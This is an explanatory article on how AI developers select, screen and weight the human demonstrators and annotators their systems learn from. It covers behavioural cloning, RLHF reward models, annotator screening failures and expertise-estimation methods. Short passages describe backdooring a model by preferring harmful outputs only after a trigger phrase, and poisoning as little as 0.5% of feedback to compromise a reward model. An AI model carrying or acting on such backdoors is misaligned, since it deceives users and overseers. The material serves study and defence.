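# Choosing which human demonstrators and annotators an AI system should learn from

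## What does it mean for a learner to choose whom to imitate?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to act as people acted in recorded examples. These people, called demonstrators, may be drivers, chess players, or teleoperators who steer a robot arm with hand controls while a computer logs the camera images and motor commands. Training produces a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that gives a probability to each action in each situation. Other systems, especially chatbots, learn partly from annotators, who rate or compare the systems' outputs. In both cases, the system's behaviour depends on particular people, who differ in skill, care and what they want. A learner that chooses whom to imitate, or a developer who chooses for it, must decide how much weight to give each person.

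Standard definitions of imitation learning leave out the choice of whom to imitate. In the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the agent imitates one or more "proficient agents", known collectively as "the expert". But the demonstrators in a large dataset may not all be proficient. Robomimic, a collection of robot demonstrations, comes from six teleoperators whom its makers labelled Better, Okay and Worse, two of each. According to *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), policies trained on the Better pair's demonstrations succeed more often, and on one task the Worse pair took 1.93 times as long per demonstration, on average, as the Better pair. The paper measures such differences with a "data multiple", the number of demonstrations needed from one group divided by the number needed from another to reach the same success rate.

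### Cloning copies the mixture

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) calls the most prevalent method in the current literature. It treats imitation as prediction. The dataset D consists of pairs, a situation s and the action a that a demonstrator took there, and training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises the loss

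$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right],$$

where π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Nothing in the formula refers to who took the action, or to whether it was a good one.

Suppose 70% of the records at a fork in a road come from a driver who correctly turns left, and 30% from a driver who turns right. If the policy turns left with probability p, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. So a perfectly trained policy turns right 30% of the time. Its probability of getting through ten such forks without an error is 0.7^10, about 3%, although the majority driver would get through every time. More data from the same drivers in the same proportions would only bring the policy closer to turning right exactly 30% of the time. Leaving out the second driver's records would raise the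 probability of an error-free run from about 3% to 100%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If data is unlimited and everyone in a pool of people is equally likely to supply the action in any situation, the cloned policy is the plain average of their action distributions, and it never earns a higher expected reward than the best person in the pool.

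The policy can sometimes avoid this problem by nearly always taking the most probable action, instead of drawing actions in proportion to their learned probabilities. Engineers call this sampling at low temperature. At the fork, the policy would then turn left every time. Zhang and colleagues showed that this amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators, and they tested it on chess. Networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played at a rating of around 1,500 at very low temperature. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the paper connects with less diverse data. The vote helps when people make different mistakes, so that the right move still gets the most votes. If the driver who turns right supplies 70% of the data, the policy will turn the wrong way at all ten forks.

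### Preferences pass through a reward model

Annotators affect a system differently from demonstrators. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as having two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, to people's judgements. They then train the system to produce outputs that score well.

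The usual bridge from judgements to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′,

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either. With a lead of one point, people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points, about 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula is based on the idea that each item has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The second stage usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy,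 as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out.

If 70% of the comparisons favour y and 30% favour y′, the fitted scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. How often the optimal policy gives the minority's answer then depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy prefers y at odds of exp(0.85/λ) to 1. With λ = 1, that is the same 70–30 split as in cloning. With λ = 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the minority's answer. This is welcome if the 30% were slips, but the minority may have been right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) objects that current techniques model differences among evaluators as noise, so the majority wins wherever preferences differ. Such differences are common, since the paper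 collects agreement rates of only 63% to 77%, both among annotators and between annotators and researchers.

### A faithful imitator is only as safe as its demonstrator

Perhaps a sufficiently cautious imitator would not need to choose whom to imitate. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a very cautious imitator that learns while it acts, in a world that never resets, and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. It keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator, weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's actions so far, and considers only the few with the highest weights. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those top models assigns to it. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose a driver can only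 turn left or right, and one top model gives left a probability of 0.7 while the other gives it 0.9. The imitator then turns left with probability 0.7, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2.

In a toy simulation of a travel agency, with about half a million candidate models, this imitator requested help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. The simulated clients would quit if they had clear evidence of wrong recommendations, but none quit.

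The paper's last theorem bounds the probability of a bad event under the imitator in terms of the event's probability had the demonstrator acted throughout. As the demonstrator's probability goes to zero, so does the bound, though much more slowly. The theorem therefore gives some assurance about the imitator if the demonstrator would hardly ever crash the car, but none if the demonstrator crashes regularly. Cohen and colleagues do not say so in these words, but it follows that a faithful imitator is only as safe as the person it imitates. If a driver turns right at 30% of forks, the cautious imitator converges on the same rate, and asking the driver more questions does not change that rate.

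This relative guarantee holds only if the true demonstrator is among the candidate models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. The number of questions the imitator has to ask is also disputed. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post in which the authors presented the result, constructed a case with N candidate models in which the imitator has to ask on all N decisions, and N could be astronomically large. One of the authors agreed that the worst case is at least that bad but thought it far-fetched, since a real observation would usually rule out half or more of the rival models at once. However many questions are needed, somebody has to pick the demonstrator before the theorem is of any use.

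### Four kinds of troublesome source

An unskilled person wants the right outcome but often misses it, which mostly shows up in data as noise around good behaviour. The non-expert operators who recorded robot data for *RoboDrop* (2026) fumbled grasps and made needless movements while pursuing the same goal as everyone else. But lack of skill can also cause consistent errors. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes imprecise feedback, which varies from one occasion to the next, from biased feedback, which errs in a constant direction. A novice with a bad habit produces both kinds of error, and collecting more data averages out only the imprecision.

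Careless annotators, who could do the task but pay no attention, can be hard to identify by how random their answers are. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested whether spammers answer more randomly, using two datasets in which earlier quality checks had flagged real spammers, 19 of 123 annotators in one and 40 of 207 in the other. Most spammers' answers had the same statistical profile as everyone else's. The minority who stood out tended to repeat one answer, which made them less random than the honest annotators. At the fork described above, a driver who always turns left without looking would be mistaken for an expert because the choice is so consistent.

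A hostile source gives wrong data on purpose. In the simplest case, it consistently reverses the correct answer, for example by turning right wherever left is correct. Such data are more useful than random answers, because a learner that knew about the reversal could flip every answer. A subtler attacker is accurate nearly all the time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an annotator who plants a backdoor in the trained model by preferring harmful outputs only when a trigger phrase appears. The paper calls the feasibility of this attack unclear, but notes that a similar one has worked with very few examples when developers train a model on written instructions and answers.

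A demonstrator may also be honest but want something else. The driver who turns right may live down that road. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for disagreement that comes from inattention, error or unclear guidelines. Where annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, it treats their disagreement as signal to capture and analyse. Honest dissent appears in the data as a consistent difference, which on a question with two answers is identical to a consistent reversal. A learner needs many questions to tell a dissenter from a crude saboteur, who also reverses answers on matters of plain fact. How far a learner can tell lack of skill from intent, or bad faith from dissent, is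 a separate and hard question.

People also don't fit neatly into these four categories. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently each annotator in the PluriHarms dataset answered questions on the same theme, compared with a random baseline for that annotator. Most were more consistent than their baseline, but the scores varied continuously, with no gap between consistent and inconsistent annotators. A developer who sets a cutoff will therefore separate some annotators with almost identical scores.

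### Five points at which selection can happen

Developers can act on differences between people at five points, and each requires different knowledge.

| Point of selection | What the developer or learner needs | Must the data record who supplied them? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | A test whose results predict later quality | No, if the test comes first |
| Removal of people | A reliability score for each person | Yes |
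| Removal of single examples | A standard for judging each example | No |
| Weighting during training | A way to estimate reliability from the data | Yes, if the weights belong to people |
| Choice of whom to ask | Each person's likely reliability on the next question | Yes, or a fresh test of each person |

The simplest form of selection to picture is at recruitment. *RoboCrowd* (2024), a project that crowdsources robot demonstrations, found that how smoothly users completed a tutorial was positively but loosely correlated with the quality of their later work, which is good enough for initial screening. An entry test cannot catch somebody who gets tired or turns hostile later. It can also select for opinions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that OpenAI chose evaluators for their agreement with researchers' judgements.

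Removing a person discards their good records along with the bad. Fleisig and colleagues ranked annotators by reliability scores and dropped the lowest, but people who merely disagreed often received low scores.

A learner that judges each demonstration separately does not need to know who gave it or to accept or reject everything one person did, but someone still has to supply a standard of quality. *RoboDrop* scores demonstrations without any information about the operator, but its experiments set aside ten episodes per task from proficient operators as clean validation data, so somebody had to know who was proficient. Quality is also not always visible. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of a teleoperator who successfully picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, a grip that tends to slip when a robot copies it. The paper adds that even human experts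 can find it difficult to say which demonstrations are unreliable.

Weighting keeps every demonstrator in the data but gives some more influence than others. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) estimate demonstrators' skill and learn the policy together. They need to know who supplied each demonstration, but not how skilled that person is. Their example is an archive of chess games that lists the players' names but not their ratings. The weights can also vary with the situation, so someone who washes dishes well but vacuums badly can count for more on dishwashing than on vacuuming.

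A system that is still collecting data can choose whom to learn from next. Cohen and colleagues' imitator has only one demonstrator, so it decides only when to ask. With several people available, the learner also has to predict who will answer well. To help with this, Metz and colleagues mention adding a few skill-assessment questions that test an annotator's knowledge of the field, so that an expert's judgement can outweigh a layperson's on difficult items.

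Much of this depends on records of who produced each example, which often do not exist. Many open preference datasets omit annotator identities, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes. MultiPref includes them, but HelpSteer2 does not, so the researchers used the index of each annotation as a stand-in for the annotator. They still report gains, but stress that the stand-ins are not meant to recover the real people. A pseudonym would have been enough, because a learner only has to know that two records came from the same person. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends that teams keep anonymised operator identifiers along with each operator's level of training, interface set-up and work periods. Such identifiers are easy to record during collection but hard to reconstruct afterwards.

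## How do AI developers screen the people who supply their training data, and what gets through?

AI developers often hire annotators through intermediaries such as Scale AI and Mercor, which recruit contractors and assign them tasks. Applicants usually have to pass a test. Their work may then include hidden test questions whose answers the developer already knows. The developer or the intermediary can also compare each person's labels with other people's, have senior annotators review samples of the work, and ban annotators who do badly. These checks assume contracted workers, since a developer can hardly require the unpaid users who rate a deployed chatbot's answers to pass a test first.

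### Questions with known answers

In a qualification test, applicants complete sample items for which the developer has an answer key, and the developer admits those who score above a cutoff. Developers can keep testing annotators on the job by mixing known-answer questions into their work. If one in every twenty items is a known-answer question, an annotator who labels 200 items answers ten test questions without knowing which they are.

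Suppose each of the ten questions has two options and the cutoff is eight correct. For someone who guesses, there are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 45 contain exactly eight right answers, 10 contain nine, and 1 contains ten. The guesser therefore passes with probability

$$P(\text{at least 8 of 10})=\frac{45+10+1}{1024}=\frac{56}{1024}\approx 5.5\%.$$

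About 55 out of 1,000 guessers would pass the test, while an honest annotator who is right 85% of the time would fail it about 18% of the time. With forty questions and a cutoff of 32, a guesser's chance of passing falls to about 1 in 11,000, but the honest annotator still fails about 14% of the time. A longer test also costs more, because someone has to establish the right answers and the developer learns nothing new from the items.

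These odds are for a single attempt. A guesser who takes the ten-question test ten times under different names has about a 43% chance of passing at least once. Bans therefore matter mostly because they limit retries, and they only work if the banned person cannot open another account.

A saboteur who recognises the test questions can answer them correctly, answer all the others wrongly, and still pass at any cutoff. Test questions are easy to recognise if they repeat, if workers compare notes, or if they are more clear-cut than the rest, which is hard to avoid. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on training language models this way, explains that its questions had no unambiguous right answer, especially when two outputs were similar, and that similar pairs played a large role in the training. A developer who wants an answer key therefore has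 to pick the easy pairs. Known-answer questions are good at catching people who don't read the text, but they reveal much less about anyone's judgement on close calls.

### Agreement with other people

When there is no answer key, developers can compare people's labels with each other. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes two standard criteria. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same example the same label. Expert–annotator agreement is how often an annotator's labels match an expert's, and developers use it to keep only the annotators who match often. Some developers also single out the annotators who agree most with researchers, whom *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) calls "super raters".

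Agreement can be low even when everyone is fairly accurate. If two people each pick the better of two answers with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.84, that is about 73%, so an annotator exactly as accurate as the researcher who wrote the test would tend to miss a 75% cutoff. Even a perfect annotator would agree with that researcher only 84% of the time.

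Shared mistakes raise agreement scores. Two annotators who always choose the longer answer agree 100% of the time, however bad the longer answers are. A low score can reflect honest disagreement, and whether that is a problem depends on what the annotators' answers are meant to represent.

### Two policies from 2022

OpenAI relied partly on agreement when it chose annotators for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that it trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and selected those who would supply training data with a four-part test:

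1. Applicants flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and OpenAI's researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. Applicants ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Applicants wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. Applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, but wanted a team that covered a broad range of areas between them.

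The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings, and an average grade of 6 for the writing. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively. The 75% target was still demanding. The same paper cites an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. The tasks differed, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a researcher from the earlier project might well have missed OpenAI's cutoff.

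OpenAI's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group hired from the same vendors without the screening test. The stated margins of error do not overlap. The test was mainly meant to find people alert to harmful content, so this is not strong evidence against it, but it does suggest that OpenAI could have had at least as much consistency without it. OpenAI hired the second group to find out whether outsiders would like InstructGPT too, and its members also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

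In another check, the researchers divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out of training and 72.4% of those made by the groups they had learned from, so individual quirks made little difference within the team. A quirk shared by the whole team because of how its members were selected would not show up in this comparison.

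Anthropic, by contrast, selected annotators by their writing and their conversations with the model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that they did not filter annotators by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers, and they found writing easier to check. Anthropic began with US-based workers who held a "master" qualification on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It evaluated only the most prolific, roughly 20 people who supplied about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It banned only a small number of workers, for very low-quality data.

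Bai and colleagues later found that Anthropic's researchers and the annotators agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. They suspected the sample was poor, because their reward models also did worse on it than on the full test set. But the largest reward model, trained on the annotators' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. We would expect this if many of the annotators' mistakes were independent and cancelled out in training, and it supports Anthropic's decision to use a large and varied crowd.

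Errors that many annotators share don't cancel out. Anthropic told its annotators that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A reward model fitted to such choices would learn to reward invented links. Adding more annotators or checking writing style would not prevent this, nor would filtering by agreement among annotators if most of them had the same habit.

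The two papers do not show which policy is better. Anthropic's project differed from OpenAI's in its tasks, instructions and models. OpenAI's unscreened annotators also supplied no training data, so their effect on a finished model is unknown.

### What outsiders can see of screening now

Large technology companies usually do not disclose even which data-work firms they rely on, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an assessment of AI developers' openness cited in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026). Dias also describes an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, which found at least 30 platforms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Because suppliers are often unnamed, outsiders rely largely on reports from intermediaries, workers and journalists to learn how screening is currently done.

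*Humans in the machine*, from bianet, describes the entrance test at platforms that recruit highly qualified contractors. An AI avatar interviews the applicant by video. The software analyses the technical depth of the answers. It also counts filler words and measures pace and enunciation to judge how logically the applicant thinks. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but that figure doesn't show whether it rejects the right people. Experienced AI workers and people with doctorates have complained online that they can see no pattern in who gets in. Rejected applicants are not neutral judges, but platforms could test their complaint by comparing interview scores with the quality of later work, as RoboCrowd did with its tutorial.

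An interview also tests only the person who attends it, so anyone who later buys that person's account starts work with a test result someone else earned. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports on a black market in European accounts for AI-training work. One post showed the dashboard of an account at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI.

### Reports of what gets through

The evidence of failures comes from press reports and a trade union's survey. Most of these sources rely on leaked documents and interviews with a few workers, so they are evidence that some failures occur, but not of how often. Several of the companies dispute or qualify the accounts.

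Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a June 2025 report by the magazine Inc. on Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale was supposed to staff a programme called "Bulba Experts" with specialists, but internal documents described large amounts of "spam", including gibberish, false information and machine-written reasoning. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees that clients required, and that the department in charge of assignments once sent the manager's team 800 spammers. Some of the people Scale caught came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. A ban achieves little when people can return this way, because each new attempt gives them another chance to get through.

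Scale's memos and guidelines also called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such bans exclude every honest worker in those countries, and spammers can evade them by using a VPN to hide their location. A Scale spokesperson rejected the report as full of inaccuracies and told Inc. that the documents showed clear safeguards that removed spam before anything reached customers. Both sides may be partly right, since a company can receive a lot of spam and still filter out most of it. It is not known how much spam, if any, ended up in Google's training data.

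A hidden check also depends on keeping project materials private. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open and found at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Instructions help honest annotators do good work, but a dishonest annotator can also use them to learn what reviewers want to see.

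Sometimes the rules require people to do tasks they aren't qualified for. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change in the instructions for contractors who rate the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot through an outsourcing firm, GlobalLogic. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), raters had previously been told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. They were now told not to skip such tasks, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche question about cardiology, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

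Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. If so, the change mattered more for evaluation than for training. The note is a sensible safeguard in principle, because a learner could give less weight to ratings that carry it, but it works only if it stays attached to the rating and someone uses it.

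Poorly matched assignments may be common. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87% of respondents reported regularly getting tasks for which they were not adequately trained. Of those who had a target time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns for these workers, which is a reason to treat its figures with some caution. If the figures are even roughly right, some errors that look like carelessness or lack of skill result from how employers organise the work, and replacing the annotators would not remove them.

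The most recent reports concern annotators who use chatbots to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can each involve more than 10,000 people, and obtained internal documents. Two of the contractors said employers had fired people for using AI. One admitted using it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of the work.

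According to the documents, senior contractors are meant to catch such cases by looking for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judging the overall pattern. They may not use AI-detection tools, which their instructions describe as unreliable, whereas Scale's supervisors had been advised to use one. They also must not tell suspects which signs they noticed, because that would make the next attempt harder to spot. This secrecy has the same weakness as the secrecy around known-answer questions, since contractors can work out the signs for themselves. Honest people whose writing happens to show these signs may also be suspected, and they can't easily defend themselves against evidence they aren't shown.

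Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, which replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the 404 Media report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

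Dismissals show only who got caught. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that AI trainers told New Scientist that chatbot use was widespread despite bans and monitoring, and one claimed that only the most careless got caught. Screening annotators by how often they agree with each other could make the problem worse, because those who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree. If two out of three do this, the honest third looks like the unreliable one.

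Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, not necessarily OpenAI. This contractor admitted either choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst. Someone who did each half the time would get only a quarter of questions with two options right, and would pass the eight-out-of-ten test about once in 2,400 attempts. If the companies hid questions with known answers in the work and acted on the results, this contractor probably either recognised them or sabotaged only a small part of the work.

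The contractor was unsure how much difference the sabotage made, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too. The random choices favour no particular answer, so they mostly dilute the data, but having many other raters offers less protection against deliberate corruption. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that corrupting as little as 0.5% of the annotations could compromise a reward model, although it took around 5% to affect the final trained system, in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

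## Can a learner work out who is skilled without being told?

Entry tests and hidden questions only work if someone already knows the right answers. Often a developer has only the data and a record of who supplied each item. If several people have answered the same questions, the developer may be able to estimate both how reliable each person is and what the right answers were. A similar idea works for demonstrations, but the problem is harder and requires stronger assumptions.

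### When people label the same items

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the truth about the patient. Their method alternates between two steps, which Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes in the documentation of its own version:

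1. Treat everyone's error rates as known, and calculate how probable each possible answer is for each item.
2. Treat those probabilities as known, and recalculate everyone's error rates.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo look at the same 20 X-rays and say whether a bone is broken. All three agree on 12. Cleo alone disagrees on five, Ben alone on two, and Ana alone on one. The learner starts by assuming the majority is always right, which gives Ana an accuracy of 95%, Ben 90% and Cleo 75%.

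Ana disagrees with both Ben and Cleo on one X-ray. We assume that breaks are present in half of all X-rays and that the three make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cleo are right, the chance of this pattern of answers is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 0.034. If Ana is right, it is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25 ≈ 0.024. The probability that the majority is right is therefore 0.034/(0.034 + 0.024), or about 59%. In step 2, Ben and Cleo each get credit for 0.59 of a correct answer on this X-ray, and Ana gets 0.41.

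After one round over all 20 X-rays, Ana's estimated accuracy is still 95%, but Ben's has fallen to 89% and Cleo's to 72%. By the third round, the probability that Ben and Cleo were right about the X-ray on which they outvoted Ana is below one half. The estimates settle at about 98%, 86% and 71%, and the probability that Ana was right about that X-ray is then 79%.

Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a table of error rates for each annotator instead of a single accuracy, so it can distinguish someone who misses breaks from someone who reports breaks that aren't there. It can also use an annotator who is nearly always wrong, because that person's "broken" is good evidence for "not broken".

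The learner has to assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong, because the labels alone can't show this. Accuracies of 2%, 14% and 29% would fit the labels on the same 20 X-rays equally well if every true answer were the opposite of what the learner thinks.

### From labels to demonstrations

Not everyone has to label every item. The user guide for Stan, a programming language for statistics, says that extending the method to incomplete ratings is relatively straightforward. But people's labels still have to overlap, and demonstrations may hardly do so. For example, a driver who turns left at one fork never reaches the forks that lie to the right. Two demonstrators may also choose different actions without either making a mistake, as when one cook chops the carrots first and another the onions.

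Beliaev and colleagues deal with both problems in "Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" (ILEED). ILEED replaces the list of true answers with a policy network, which covers every situation, including those that only one person visited, and can give high probability to several actions at once.

ILEED describes each demonstrator i by a vector ω_i, a list of numbers for how good that person is at various skills. It describes each situation s by a vector f(s) of the same length, for how much each skill matters there. Nobody names the skills in advance. Training finds whatever numbers fit the data. The demonstrator's expertise level in that situation is

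$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(\langle f(s),\omega_i\rangle\big),$$

where ⟨f(s), ω_i⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

If there is a fixed set of actions A, ILEED assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy π with probability ρ_i(s) and otherwise picks an action at random:

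$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

Because robot movements vary continuously, ILEED represents the best policy for them as a blend of bell curves over possible movements. It models a less skilled demonstrator with the same curves but a wider spread. At an expertise level of 0.5, the spread is twice that of the best policy.

One of Beliaev and colleagues' worked examples has two skills, three possible actions and two demonstrators with opposite strengths. One demonstrator has the skill vector (50, −1.79). Their expertise is σ(50), practically 1, where only the first skill matters, and σ(−1.79), about 0.14, where only the second matters. In the second case, the best policy takes the best action 80% of the time, so this demonstrator takes it with probability 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86/3, about 40%. The other demonstrator takes it 80% of the time. Behavioural cloning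 averages the two and learns to take it 60% of the time, whereas ILEED can recover the 80% policy.

### Why fitting the data separates experts from novices

ILEED learns the policy, the situation vectors and the skill vectors together, by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\left[\rho_i(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}\right],$$

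where D_i contains demonstrator i's records. If every expertise level is 1, this is ordinary behavioural cloning.

Because of the logarithm, the loss is very large when an action the person took was given a low probability. A high expertise level reduces the loss for someone whose actions fit the policy, because it makes those actions more probable, while a low level limits the loss for someone whose actions don't fit, because it keeps the probability of every action near 1/|A|. With four actions, each record raises its demonstrator's expertise level if the policy gives the recorded action a probability above 25%, and lowers it if the probability is below 25%.

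At the fork, one driver always turns left and supplies 70% of the records, and the other always turns right. The loss is smallest when the left-turner has expertise 1 and the right-turner has expertise 0. The policy then always turns left, and the average loss is about 0.21, compared with 0.61 for cloning, which turns left 70% of the time and right 30%.

The policy in turn learns more from people with high expertise. How strongly a record pulls up the probability of its action depends on the weight

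$$\frac{\rho}{\rho\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\rho)/|A|}.$$

Suppose there are four actions and the policy currently gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5. If the demonstrator has expertise 0.9, the weight is 0.9/0.475 ≈ 1.89. With expertise 0.2, it is 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67. The expert's record therefore gets about 2.8 times the weight of the novice's. In cloning, both records would have a weight of 2.

Surprising actions widen the gap. If the policy gives the action a probability of only 0.05, the expert's weight rises to about 12.9 and the novice's only to 0.95, a ratio of more than 13 to 1. An unexpected action can therefore change the policy a lot if it comes from an expert, but barely changes it if it comes from a novice. It also lowers the expert's rating. At expertise 0.9, one such action pushes the rating down more than five times as hard as the expected action pushed it up.

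The policy and the estimates of skill are learned from each other, so training can get stuck on a poor solution. Beliaev and colleagues therefore repeat training up to 20 times from random starting points and keep the run that makes the data most probable. In a small simulated world with lava, this raised the policy's chance of outperforming the best demonstrator from 63% to 95%. In another, where the agent has to unlock a door, the policy never outperformed the best demonstrator, however many times they restarted training.

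### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose one driver turns left at the fork 90% of the time and another 70%. These rates fit expertise levels of 0.8 and 0.4 if the best policy always turns left, but they fit levels of 1 and 0.5 equally well if the best policy turns left 90% of the time. More records of these drivers at this fork would not help a learner tell which explanation is right.

Skills shared between situations can help the learner. If one situation requires exactly the combined skills of two others, each demonstrator's expertise in it follows from their expertise in those two, so the learner cannot freely adjust its estimate of that expertise to fit a wrong policy. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy gives a lower loss than any other if every situation overlaps with others in this way and the expertise levels don't happen to match up under some wrong policy. Such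 a coincidence has to hold for every demonstrator at once, so it becomes less likely as the number of demonstrators grows.

The proof also assumes that the learner knows which skills each situation requires, that every demonstrator sometimes visits every situation, and that the network can represent the best policy. In practice, the learner must infer these skills from the same data, and demonstrators miss many situations.

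If each person has a single expertise level for all situations, the overlap does not help, because the learner can rescale everyone's level by the same factor. It may then rank the demonstrators correctly but get their absolute levels wrong. This error matters less when actions are discrete, because mixing in random choices does not change which action is most probable. A policy that always takes its most probable action would turn left under either explanation of the two drivers.

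### How well ILEED worked

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. Their tables cover 16 grid-world settings and seven robot settings. In the printed results, ILEED beat every listed competitor in 13 settings, tied with the best competitor in eight, and trailed it in two. The reported 21 wins therefore seem to include the eight ties.

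The grid worlds are small simulated mazes. Each setting had ten simulated demonstrators, who followed an already trained policy some of the time and otherwise acted at random. The baselines were behavioural cloning and GAIL, which trains a policy to act so much like the demonstrators that a classifier can't tell them apart. Unlike behavioural cloning and the method being tested, GAIL has to act in the environment during training.

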